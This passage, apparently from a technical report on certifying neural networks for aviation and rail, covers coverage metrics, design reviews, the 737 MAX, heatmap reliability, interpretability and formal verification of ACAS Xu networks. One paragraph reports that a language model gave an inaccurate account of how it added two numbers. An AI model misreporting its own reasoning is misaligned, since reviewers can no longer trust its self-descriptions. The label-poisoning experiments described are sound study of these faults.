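| Boundary coverage | Outputs above or below the training range | (neurons pushed above + neurons pushed below) / (2 × number of neurons) |
| Strong activation coverage | Outputs above the training range | neurons pushed above / number of neurons |
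| Top-k coverage | A place among the k most active neurons of the layer | neurons that reach the top k at least once / number of neurons |

*NeuraL Coverage* (NLC), from 2023, uses no thresholds or sections. For each layer, it adds up the absolute covariances between all pairs of neurons, which measure how strongly their outputs vary together, and divides by the square of the number of neurons. It then sums the results across layers. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC isn't a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests drive a neuron to +10 and −10, the variance of its output is 100. Two further tests at +5 and −5 bring it down to 62.5. NLC's designers avoid this by ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues shuffled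 the same test images and saw differences of up to 10.4%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team could never tell an assessor that it had reached full coverage.

The closest relative of MC/DC comes from Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, a group that included researchers from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. In the simplest version, *sign-sign coverage*, the tests cover a pair of neurons (a, b) if they include two inputs for which:

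- the sign of a changes,
- every other neuron in a's layer keeps its sign,
- the sign of b changes.

Three further versions replace one or both of the sign changes with a sufficiently large change in value.

The reasoning behind sign-sign coverage is sound, but the criterion is hard to meet. Switching from one photograph of a railway signal to another will probably flip many neurons in a layer, and the criterion requires exactly one to flip, so a team would have to construct most of its test pairs artificially. Measuring coverage also takes a lot of computation, because a set of 5,000 tests contains about 12.5 million pairs of inputs to compare. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) left sign-sign coverage out of their language model experiments in *Antidote or Placebo?* because of the computation it requires.

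### Whether covered tests find more faults

Researchers have mostly judged these measures by whether tests with higher coverage find more faults. In these studies, "fault" usually means an *adversarial example*, an input with a small, deliberate change that makes the network give the wrong answer.

Harel-Canada and colleagues took two standard methods of generating such examples and added a term that rewards spreading activity across a layer's neurons, which tends to raise coverage. By varying the strength of the reward and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. They then correlated each suite's coverage with the share of its images that fooled the network. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Suites with higher coverage also tended to contain images that looked less natural. As the reward went from zero to its maximum,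 the average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. This fall is weaker evidence against coverage than the correlations are, because a search with two goals will often do worse at either one.

Earlier studies had reported that high-coverage testing finds faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation. Adversarial examples are found throughout the finely divided space that structural coverage criteria define, while natural inputs are sparse in it. A tool that searches for adversarial examples will therefore find many, whatever coverage it reaches.

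Faults matter partly because developers can use them to improve the network. Yan, Tao and colleagues studied this use in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), and Yang and colleagues repeated and extended the work with four image collections. They altered training images, kept those that the network misread and that raised coverage, and retrained the network on them. The network's resistance to adversarial examples did not improve steadily as coverage rose. Yang and colleagues then retrained with misread images that had not raised coverage. They found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on 11 measures of quality (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487), though the lowest p-values do not rule out a small benefit.

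The most recent experiment separated the effect of errors on coverage from the effect of new inputs. Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 inputs that a language model handled correctly. They made one altered copy of each that the model still got right and another that it got wrong. Adding the second set raised coverage by about 0.3 percentage points more, on average, than adding the first. The effect is probably real, since 16 of the 26 differences that they could test were statistically significant, but it is far too small to guide a tester. The same measures tracked the variety of inputs much better. They tracked how widely the inputs were spread in 26 of 33 configurations, and how evenly the inputs represented the categories in 30 of 33.

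Nearly all of this evidence concerns adversarial examples. Kim and colleagues point out that coverage studies have examined other faults little or not at all, such as mistakes in the training set-up or ordinary inputs that the network processes incorrectly. The results are therefore evidence against using neuron coverage to find adversarial examples, but its value for certification remains largely unmeasured.

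### Coverage of the input domain

The other candidate measures how much of the operational design domain the tests have covered, without examining the inside of the network. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, note that measures based on a network's structure take substantial resources to use when developers repeatedly retrain it. A description of the weather or the time of day stays valid for every version of the network. The paper recommends using both kinds of measure together.

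In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues show what this involves for a level C system that reads airport signs through a camera. Their data requirements list values for six properties of an image. They tagged each image with the requirements it meets and charted how well the dataset covered them. If each combination of values is a cell, the number of cells is found by multiplying together the number of values for each property. The last three rows are invented additions that a cautious assessor might ask for.

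| Property | Values | Cells so far |
|---|---|---|
| Airport (San Francisco, Boston, San Diego) | 3 | 3 |
| Weather (fair, rain, snow, fog) | 4 | 12 |
| Time of day | 4 | 48 |
| Distance from the sign | 3 | 144 |
| Height of the camera | 3 | 432 |
| Sideways offset of the camera | 3 | 1,296 |
| Direction of the sun (invented) | 8 | 10,368 |
| Dirt on the sign (invented) | 3 | 31,104 |
| Other vehicles in view (invented) | 4 | 124,416 |

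At one image per cell and one minute per label, labelling the images for the last row would take one person about a year. Some cells are also nearly impossible to fill with a real camera, such as the 108 of the original 1,296 that require snow in San Diego. The team used flight simulators, which can produce snow there.

A weaker target needs far fewer images. Four well-chosen images could include every value of the original six properties at least once. Covering every *pair* of values, such as fog at dusk, takes at least 16, because weather and time of day alone have 16 combinations. Testers of ordinary software often settle for pairs, on the theory that one or two factors are enough to cause most failures. Kim and colleagues describe a method by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa that applies this idea to properties that a second network extracts from the images. They report that its scores correlate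 strongly with fault detection, a better record than neuron coverage has.

Tests that fill a cell are still weak evidence of how the network behaves elsewhere in that cell. Engineers choose the boundary between two distance ranges, and if they set it at 12 metres, the network's behaviour may change at 11.3. An adversarial change is too slight to move an image into another cell, so a single cell can contain both a sign that the network classifies correctly and a nearly identical one that it misclassifies. Engineers can divide the inputs into small enough cells and check them all only when a network has very few inputs.

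### Finding what nobody asked for

The standards include structural coverage mainly to expose code without a purpose. Its substitutes for neural networks can fail to expose the equivalent, as the small altitude network shows. Two tests with the landing gear up, one at 400 feet too high and one at 400 feet too low, gave 100% neuron coverage. More gear-up tests at other deviations would also cover every section of each unit's range, but they would not reveal the behaviour that depends on the landing gear.

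Now compare a network with three units:

unit 1 = max(0, d − 3)

unit 2 = max(0, −d − 3)

unit 3 = max(0, g)

score = unit 1 + unit 2 − 20 × unit 3

Its alert goes on and off for exactly the same inputs as before, but unit 3 now stays at zero in both tests and neuron coverage stops at 67%, which gives an engineer something to investigate. Neuron coverage works best in this case, because a neuron that no requirements-based test activates is comparable to a line of code that never runs, and the team could remove it and repeat the tests. But nothing in training ensures that the unwanted behaviour gets a neuron of its own. It may instead spread through neurons that also do useful work, where neuron coverage would not reveal it.

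For ordinary code, MC/DC solves this layout problem. Sign-sign coverage, if extended to the network's inputs, would require a pair of tests in which only the landing gear changes. But in the earlier network, with 11 inputs and 16 middle units, it would require a similar pair for each of the 176 connections between them. Almost every input influences almost every unit, and individual connections have no requirements, so covering a connection would confirm that the input influences the unit without showing whether that influence was intended.

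Pei and colleagues came closest to searching for an unintended function. They trained one digit recogniser on clean data and another on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled "1". They used DeepXplore to generate images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, then looked for the training images most similar to these. This correctly identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. The method worked because they had a clean network for comparison, which a team would not have if its only dataset contained an unsuspected flaw.

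Coverage of the input domain would easily expose the landing gear behaviour if the team had listed gear position as a property. A test at 400 feet with the gear down would require an alert, and the network would not give one. But that test depends on somebody having thought of the landing gear, whereas statement coverage flags line 5 even if nobody on the team did. A network that reads railway signals might respond to the shape of the mast, the leaves behind it or a mark on the camera lens. If the team's grid leaves out such a property, a dataset can fill every cell without revealing the omission.

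## Design reviews and explanations of a trained model

A railway engineer might notice that the grid omits leaves just by reading it. The standards depend heavily on people noticing such things, so reviewers read the requirements, the design and the code. At the higher assurance levels, many of these reviewers must not have written what they are reading.

### What reviewers check

Reviewers of a conventional program check different things at each level of the design. High-level requirements have to be accurate, consistent with one another and verifiable. "Turn the alert on within one second" is verifiable, but nobody could write a test for "turn the alert on promptly." The architecture, meaning the program's components and how they exchange data, has to fit the requirements and the computer. Low-level requirements also have to be accurate and consistent, and the code has to do what they describe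 and nothing more.

Much of this work consists of doing simple arithmetic and asking about cases the requirements don't cover. The altitude alert's five readings take at most half a second, well within the one-second limit. If another team takes only four readings a second instead of ten to save processing time, the fifth reading can arrive 1.25 seconds after the deviation begins. A reviewer who compares the two documents can reject that change before anyone runs a test. The same reviewer might ask what the alert should do at 270 feet. In the code, it stays on or off, as it was before. That is sensible, but neither high-level requirement mentions it, and another programmer might have chosen differently.

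### Who does the checking

In EN 50716, CENELEC keeps the roles apart because people in different roles are less likely to share a misconception, and because people who judge safety should not be under pressure from colleagues, supervisors or commercial interests. The verifier, who checks the output of each phase, and the validator, who judges whether the finished software suits its use, must not have written the requirements, the design or the code. At SIL 3 and 4, the validator must not report to the project manager. No software goes into operation without the validator's authorisation.

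From SIL 1 upwards, rail projects also need an assessor from outside the project team. The assessor has access to all the project's documents, evaluates the staff's competence, and may watch tests or request more. The assessor may work for the supplier, but only in a separate part of the organisation.

In aviation, the manufacturer's own staff do most of the reviewing and the authority audits them in stages. An FAA order on software approval names four reviews, covering planning, development, verification and final certification, which engineers call "stages of involvement", or SOI #1 to #4. At the development review, the authority is likely to check that the team followed the processes it had agreed to, according to Rapita Systems' *SOI #2*. The verification review takes place once examples of each kind of verification evidence exist, according to Rapita Systems' *SOI #3*. The team doesn't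 normally submit its test procedures, and it sometimes makes the results available for inspection instead of submitting them. Rapita Systems' *SOI #4* explains that at the final review the authority confirms that the team has resolved all earlier findings and that the design documents are complete. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) deleted part of the chapter on these reviews to allow more flexibility in conducting them.

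ISO 26262 calls its independent checks "confirmation measures". They consist of reviews of key documents, an audit of the safety process and an assessment of whether the whole product achieves functional safety. At ASIL D, the safety assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product. The standard only recommends the assessment at ASIL B, and does not require one at ASIL A.

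### How much understanding a review delivers

*Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) reported that peer reviews catch between 31% and 93% of defects, with a median of about 60%. If each reviewer independently missed 40% of the faults, two reviewers would leave 16% and three about 6%. But reviewers with the same training and assumptions tend to miss the same faults, so more will probably remain. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment similarly tended to fail on the same inputs.

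Nobody has good evidence on how much the stricter processes reduce failures in service. In one of the few direct comparisons, analysts examined finished aircraft software for Britain's Ministry of Defence and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between level A and level B software (Andy German, *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, 2003). Level A differs from level B mainly in requiring MC/DC and more independent checking, so this result is some evidence against the value of both. But the study covered anomalies in code, only about 1% of which had implications for safety, and independent reviewers may do more good by questioning the requirements. *Software for Dependable Systems*, a US National Academies report edited by Jackson, Thomas and Millett (2007), found too little data on software failures to settle such questions.

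A sceptic could conclude that critics hold neural networks to a standard of understanding that conventional software doesn't meet either. The Boeing 737 MAX partly supports this view.

### The 737 MAX

The two crashes killed 346 people. The software involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moves the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. On each flight, a single faulty sensor falsely indicated a steep angle. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots trimmed it back up, and MCAS activated again.

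*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House of Representatives committee, 2020) describes how the specification of MCAS changed. MCAS originally acted only in certain high-speed manoeuvres, when there was both a steep angle and a high acceleration, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, dropped the acceleration condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. As a result, a single bad sensor could trigger a much stronger response.

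The hazard analysis missed the danger because Boeing expected pilots to recognise an unwanted activation of MCAS and counter it with the normal controls, an assumption described in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing therefore rated the failure as major in normal flight. It checked this rating in a simulator but simulated only the movement of the stabiliser. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake and produced warnings about airspeed and altitude. MCAS met every certification requirement, but Indonesia's transport safety committee (2019) concluded in its final report on the first crash that this incomplete review and the wrong assumption about pilots had made the system's reliance on one sensor seem acceptable.

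A reviewer comparing the MCAS code with its requirements would have found nothing to object to. People who could see the whole function were best placed to object, but there may have been very few of them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. It also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate.

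The same aircraft also had an ordinary fault, a mismatch between its software and its requirements. Boeing required an alert on every 737 MAX when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the display software provided it only on aircraft with an optional angle gauge, so most of the fleet lacked it. Reviews of code against requirements are meant to catch this kind of mismatch, but Boeing's engineers noticed it only in 2017, after deliveries had begun.

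Even so, reviewers who find 60% of the faults prevent many failures. The readable design also let engineers correct MCAS precisely. According to the *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the revised software compares readings from both sensors, activates only once per event, and always leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. Engineers could state each change in advance and check that the new code implemented it.

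The MCAS case also shows that some kinds of design review would work equally well for a neural network. If MCAS had been a network, its list of inputs would still have shown only one angle-of-attack sensor, and anyone could still have challenged the assumption about how pilots would react. The most serious faults were in parts of the design that would also be documented for a network. But to correct the network, engineers would have had to retrain it, which can change every weight, or add conventional logic around it.

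### Credit for time in service

Under DO-178C, a developer may also receive some certification credit for software's service history if the developer demonstrates an equivalent level of safety. The credit depends on how long the software has run, how similar its old and new environments are, whether it has changed, and how reliably its users report problems.

By the 3/n rule, a million hours without failure supports a failure rate below about three per million hours. That could be useful evidence if a function's failure would have minor effects, but it is far too weak if the failure would be catastrophic. The 737 MAX had been in service for about 17 months when the first one crashed. Reporting also failed on that aircraft's previous flight. MCAS activated repeatedly and the crew regained control, but the Indonesian investigators found that the crew's log entries left out the continuous shaking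 of the control column and the procedure they had used to recover.

Service history is harder to use for a neural network. Its record starts over each time it is retrained. It is also difficult to show that a new environment is similar to the one where the record was built when nobody knows which features matter to the network. Finally, users are more likely to notice a blank screen than a sign-reading network's failure to detect a sign they didn't need, so a network's record is likely to undercount its errors.

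### What reviewers can examine in a network

Collins Aerospace has already put a network through such a review, a level D network that suggests cruising altitudes. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the company gave the FAA a three-part paper covering the design and intended operating conditions, the training data and process, and test results showing that the model meets its requirements. The company and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The table shows what reviewers can learn from such material.

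| Material | What a reviewer can judge | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and operational design domain | Whether they are accurate, consistent and verifiable | Whether they cover every condition that matters to the network |
| Data | Whether the examples are representative and the labels correct | Which features of the examples the network learned to use |
| Architecture | Whether the inputs are appropriate and the network runs fast enough | What the units compute after training |
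| Training plan | Whether the team justified its choices and kept the test data separate | Why training settled on these weights |
| Code that runs the network | Whether it carries out the arithmetic correctly | Whether the weights produce the intended behaviour |
| Test results | How well the network did on the tested inputs | What it does on other inputs |

Reviewing the architecture can be effective when a network has few inputs. A reviewer who sees landing gear position among the inputs of an altitude alert will ask why it is there. If nobody has a good answer, the team can remove that input and retrain, and the new network cannot respond to the gear unless another input reveals its position. The team cannot do this with an object in a camera image, because anything in view is part of the input.

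Nobody can review the learned computation itself. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes this partly to a lack of determinism, arguing that DO-178C assumes the same input always gives the same output and that a neural network breaks this assumption. That seems wrong for a network with frozen weights, which can be as repeatable as any other program. The paper is more convincing about the missing low-level design, without which a reviewer has nothing to compare the weights with. EN 50716 also calls for the verifier to report any "structures and algorithms poorly adapted to the problem", but a verifier with a list of 209 weights would struggle to identify the algorithm.

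Paying less attention to the process and more to the product would not be enough either. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft aviation standard for machine learning focuses too much on the process and too little on the product. The FAA wants evidence about the deployed model, including its precision, expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input. These are worth knowing, but engineers measure them from outside, by running the model.

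### EASA's two kinds of explanation

EASA addresses this gap with objectives for *explainability*, which its 2024 concept paper divides by audience. Nine are for developers, certification authorities and accident investigators, and ten are for people who use the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

For the first group, the applicant should identify who needs explanations and why, and choose suitable methods. The explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias, and help show that the model has no unintended behaviour, which is close to what reviewers of ordinary code look for. EASA takes its example methods from *CoDANN II*, a report it wrote with the company Daedalean. Some methods describe the model as a whole, for instance by finding the images that activate a particular unit most strongly. Others explain a single output,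 for instance with a heatmap of the parts of an image that influenced it. EASA treats these methods as illustrations and expects better ones to emerge.

The other six developer objectives, which do not concern the model's inner workings, require the system to indicate its confidence, to monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within set limits, and to record enough data for people to reconstruct events later. These records would help an investigator establish what the network received and what it did, but not why it did it.

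Explanations for users have a different purpose. They should be clear, relevant to the task, well timed and no more detailed than the situation allows. If a system can lower the landing gear by itself, for example, the crew should know beforehand, because the drag will affect the aircraft's performance. In an emergency, a pilot may have no use for an explanation until later. One objective is that each explanation should be valid, but EASA suggests no means of complying with it. This is a serious omission, because a clear and timely explanation could still mislead the pilot if it misrepresents the model.

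EASA acknowledges that its process may not make the inner design of a neural network transparent enough. In that case, the applicant considers the remaining risk and may need to add protection, such as a monitor that checks the network's output and switches to a conventional backup, or a way for the user to turn the function off. These measures can make up for gaps in explainability and in the assurance of the learning process, but not for gaps in the safety assessment. EASA also won't initially accept networks at levels A and B. Within these limits, it would allow a network that nobody fully understands, provided that other measures contain the risk. The design review can then concentrate on the monitor and the backup, which engineers can read.

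In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment. Whether they can review a network's inner workings directly depends on how good the available tools are.

### Heatmaps as review evidence

*Explainable AI* (2026) argues that heatmaps and related methods can reveal whether a model relies on physically meaningful features or on accidental correlations, and it compares these methods to structural inspection. A heatmap can reveal this only if it reflects what the model does.

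The two-unit and three-unit altitude networks are a simple test case because both sound the alert for exactly the same inputs. Many heatmaps use the *gradient*, which measures how much the score changes when one input changes slightly. Some multiply the gradient by the input's value. Suppose the aircraft is 400 feet too high (d = 4) with the gear up (g = 0). The active unit in the two-unit network computes d − 3 − 20g, so its gradient is 1 for the deviation and −20 for the gear. Multiplying by the inputs gives 4 and 0.

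| Network and method | Gear up: deviation, gear | Gear down: deviation, gear |
|---|---|---|
| Two units, gradient | 1, −20 | 0, 0 |
| Two units, gradient × input | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Three units, gradient | 1, 0 | 1, −20 |
| Three units, gradient × input | 4, 0 | 4, −20 |

(The three-unit row for the plain gradient follows the usual software convention that a unit sitting exactly at its threshold has a gradient of zero.)

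With the gear up, only one of the four combinations shows that the gear matters. With the gear down, neither method shows this for the two-unit network, even though the gear is suppressing the alert. The result depends on the method and on an internal arrangement that does not affect the alert. A tester could learn more by switching the gear input and running the network again, which would change the alert in both networks.

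Studies of larger networks have found similar problems. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful heatmap should change substantially. Plain gradients passed this test, but a popular method called guided backpropagation produced nearly the same maps after the researchers randomised the upper layers. Such maps largely trace the edges of objects, so they look convincing whatever the network has learned.

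A design review also has to find behaviour that nobody suspects, so passing the test is not enough. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted false clues in training images, such as a blurred background, and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on them. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective when the user did not already know about the clue, especially if it was hard to see. Some heatmaps also pointed to a clue in networks that did not use it.

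In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that several widely used methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a network will respond to certain changes in its input. They found that running the model repeatedly on altered inputs worked better for some of these predictions.

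A reviewer can still use heatmaps to form hypotheses to test. If the heatmap for a railway signal highlights the mast instead of the lamp, the team can edit the mast in a set of images and see whether the network's answers change. The results on the edited images are then the evidence. A heatmap that highlights the lamp does not justify skipping this test, and no collection of heatmaps can show that the network contains no unintended function.

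### Tracing the internal computation

Other researchers have tried to follow the computation itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a substitute model that imitates the original but has units that are easier to interpret, and graphed how these units contributed to an answer. They then suppressed or activated some of the corresponding patterns in the original model to see whether its output changed as they had predicted from the graph.

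"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths that a language model used to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the answer while the other determined that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. But when a user asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. A reviewer therefore cannot accept a model's account of its own reasoning as a design document.

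The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), reports that the substitute's next word matched the original's about half the time. These results are impressive for a model that nobody designed to be readable, but they would be weak evidence in a design review. Each graph explains one answer to one prompt, whereas a low-level requirement describes what a program does for every input. An unintended function could also be at work in any of the prompts that had no satisfactory explanation, which were the majority.

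Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, tried to make the network itself easier to read. In *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, they trained small language models while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each unit had few connections. They then searched for the smallest part of the model that could perform each of several simple tasks on Python code. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A few units detected the opening mark and distinguished single from double, and a later step copied the right kind to the end. This part of the model could still do the task when the researchers disabled everything else, and the model failed at the task when they disabled only this part.

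A reviewer could use a description like that because it identifies the parts, explains what each one does, and makes a claim that another engineer can check by disabling units. For more complicated tasks, though, the researchers could explain the mechanism only partially. They also studied only tasks they had chosen and did not account for the rest of the model, which is where a reviewer would look for an equivalent of line 5. The models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. The extra computation would matter less for a compact network with a single job, such as suggesting cruising altitudes. The units needed for that job might make up most of the network, and engineers might be able to investigate the rest one by one.

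## Formal verification of neural networks

Formal verification, unlike inspecting a network's units one by one, does not require anyone to work out what each unit does. An engineer states a property, for example that the alert sounds whenever the aircraft is more than 300 feet off, and a program tries to prove that the property holds for every input in a given range or to find an input that breaks it. Aviation authorities already accept such proofs for ordinary code in place of some tests.

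### Proof in place of tests

The rules are in RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), usually called DO-333. Brown, Delseny and colleagues describe the drafting group's reasoning in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*. A method qualifies only if it is *sound*, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. A sound method may still fail to reach an answer.

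*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that Airbus has used proof on parts of the critical software of the A380, A350 and A400M. An engineer writes each low-level requirement as a logical formula, with a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. A proof tool then tries to show that the code turns every permitted input into a permitted output. For the altitude alert, one formula would be that the alert is off whenever the deviation is below 250 feet. Airbus found that proof took less effort overall than testing each unit of code, partly because proofs are easy to repeat after a change. The proof concerns the source code, so the team must also show that the compiler preserved the property, and it must still test the finished program.

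Structural coverage does not apply to a proof, so DO-333 replaces it with four activities. These activities would work very differently for the two forms of the altitude alert.

| Activity | Altitude alert in ordinary code | Altitude alert as a network |
|---|---|---|
| Prove each requirement for all inputs, and justify any assumptions | Feasible | Feasible for a small network |
| Show that the requirements give an output for every input | Exposes the missing requirement for 270 feet | The same |
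| Show that outputs depend only on the intended inputs | Exposes line 5, because the alert depends on the landing gear | Almost every output depends on every input |
| Review the code for parts that no requirement explains | Reviewers look for code that can never run | Reviewers cannot read the weights |

The third activity is better than coverage at finding line 5, because it exposes the dependence on the landing gear even if a programmer has merged that line into another. For a network, it can do little more than list the inputs.

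### A proof about two units

The two-unit altitude network is small enough to verify by hand. As before, d is the deviation in hundreds of feet and g is 1 when the landing gear is down.

unit 1 = max(0, d − 3 − 20g)

unit 2 = max(0, −d − 3 − 20g)

score = unit 1 + unit 2

Suppose the component that receives the score can't handle values above 10. The engineer wants to prove that, with the gear up, the score stays below this limit for any deviation up to 1,000 feet in either direction, which means d is between −10 and 10.

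The simplest method computes the range of possible values layer by layer. The sum inside unit 1 is d − 3, which lies between −13 and 7, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 7. The same is true of unit 2. Adding the two gives a score between 0 and 14, a range too wide to prove the property. The method treats the units separately, ignoring that both receive the same d and can't both be large at once.

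A *case split* recovers that fact. Each unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which either passes its sum on (active) or outputs zero (inactive). If unit 1 is active, then d is at least 3, the sum inside unit 2 is at most −6, and unit 2 outputs zero. The score is then d − 3, which is at most 7. If unit 1 is inactive, the score is the output of unit 2 alone, which is also at most 7. The property therefore holds in both cases.

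Modern tools often avoid a split by passing straight lines through the layers instead of plain ranges. On the range from −13 to 7, a ReLU's output never rises above the line that joins its values at the two ends. That gives:

unit 1 ≤ 0.35d + 3.5

unit 2 ≤ −0.35d + 3.5

The terms in d cancel when the lines are added, so the score is at most 7 without any split.

A more important property is that the alert sounds whenever the aircraft is between 400 and 1,000 feet too high, whatever the position of the gear. Unit 2 is always off in this range. The sum inside unit 1 lies between −19 and 7, so the unit can be on or off, and the tool checks the two cases separately. In the off case, it finds a counterexample, an input with d = 4 and g = 1, where the score is zero and the alert does not sound. The tool has found the equivalent of line 5 without anyone having to think of the landing gear, because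 the range of inputs included both gear positions.

Verification is difficult because n undecided units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient on every network. A tool has to settle most units without splitting on them.

### The collision avoidance networks

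The best-known test of these methods concerns ACAS X, a family of systems that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Its designers describe an encounter by quantities such as the intruder's distance and direction. A computer then calculates a score for each advisory in each situation and stores the scores in a table. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can advise a weak or strong turn to either side, or report that the aircraft is clear of conflict.

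Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) that the full horizontal table for ACAS Xu takes up hundreds of gigabytes. A version thinned out 180-fold still has 120 million grid points with five scores each, over 2 GB in all, while older certified aircraft computers would need a table smaller than about 120 MB. They trained a network to reproduce the scores in about a thousandth of the space.

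With ordinary training, which treated all errors in the scores alike, the network matched the table's turn advisories only 72% to 74% of the time. The best and second-best scores are often nearly equal, so a small error can change the advice. Penalising errors that changed the advice more heavily raised agreement to between 90% and 94%. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. But simulations cover a finite number of encounters, and the network still disagreed with the table on some turns.

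Katz and colleagues set out to prove properties of a later version, which used 45 networks for different combinations of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network had five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers. Their tool, Reluplex, extends a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, then repairs the mismatch. It splits the problem into cases only after repairing the same unit five times. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to resolve the rest.

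They checked ten properties. The hours below are totals over all the networks with a result.

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit (low scores are best) | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Violated in 35 networks, proved for 1 | 23 hours |
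| 3. With an intruder directly ahead, the network never reports "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| 4. The same, in a different set of encounters | Proved for 42 networks | 3 hours |
| 5. For a near intruder approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for 1 network | – |
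| 8. With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated in 1 network | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent within a particular region | Each proved for 1 network | 50, 28 and 6 hours |

The violation of property 8 confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The method found a real fault and supplied an input that reproduces it.

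Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call the properties themselves "only sanity checks". A network can give sensible advice at each moment and still lead two aircraft to collide over the next minute. They therefore combined bounds on the network's output with a model of how the aircraft move, and calculated every position the aircraft could reach. If none of these is a near collision, the system is safe under the model's assumptions.

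They did this for simplified systems that imitate ACAS X. The vertical system gave the same advice as its table only 94.9% of the time, but they still proved it safe, which suggests that many disagreements with the table are harmless. The result holds only if both aircraft stay within stated limits on acceleration or turn rate, and the vertical analysis assumes an intruder in level flight. When they relaxed the limits far enough, they could no longer rule out a near collision.

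These networks are research prototypes, and this work does not show that aircraft carry them. Julian and Kochenderfer describe the decision logic of the ACAS X family as a large numeric table, and networks as a suggested way to compress it. ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, was already an international standard when they wrote.

### What the tools can handle now

Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 teams with 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splits and runs on graphics processors. The time limits reflect an expectation that such tools will be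 much faster than Reluplex. The problems in one benchmark may take at most six hours in total, so a set of 100 would get under four minutes each on average.

The competition's benchmarks still include the ACAS Xu networks, along with image classifiers such as VGGNet-16, which has about 138 million weights, some 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. The tools don't necessarily solve every problem set for VGGNet-16, and the properties are often much narrower. A typical property is that the network's answer for a single image stays the same if every pixel changes by no more than a small amount. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks "an open problem".

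### Safety nets

Proving ten properties of a network leaves most of its advice unchecked. To build a *safety net* for the rest, engineers compare the network with the original table on every input and store the correct advice wherever the network is wrong. During flight, the system checks this list first and uses the network only when the input is not on it.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues built two such systems for the simplified versions of ACAS X and compared them with 2021 work by Mathieu Damour and colleagues.

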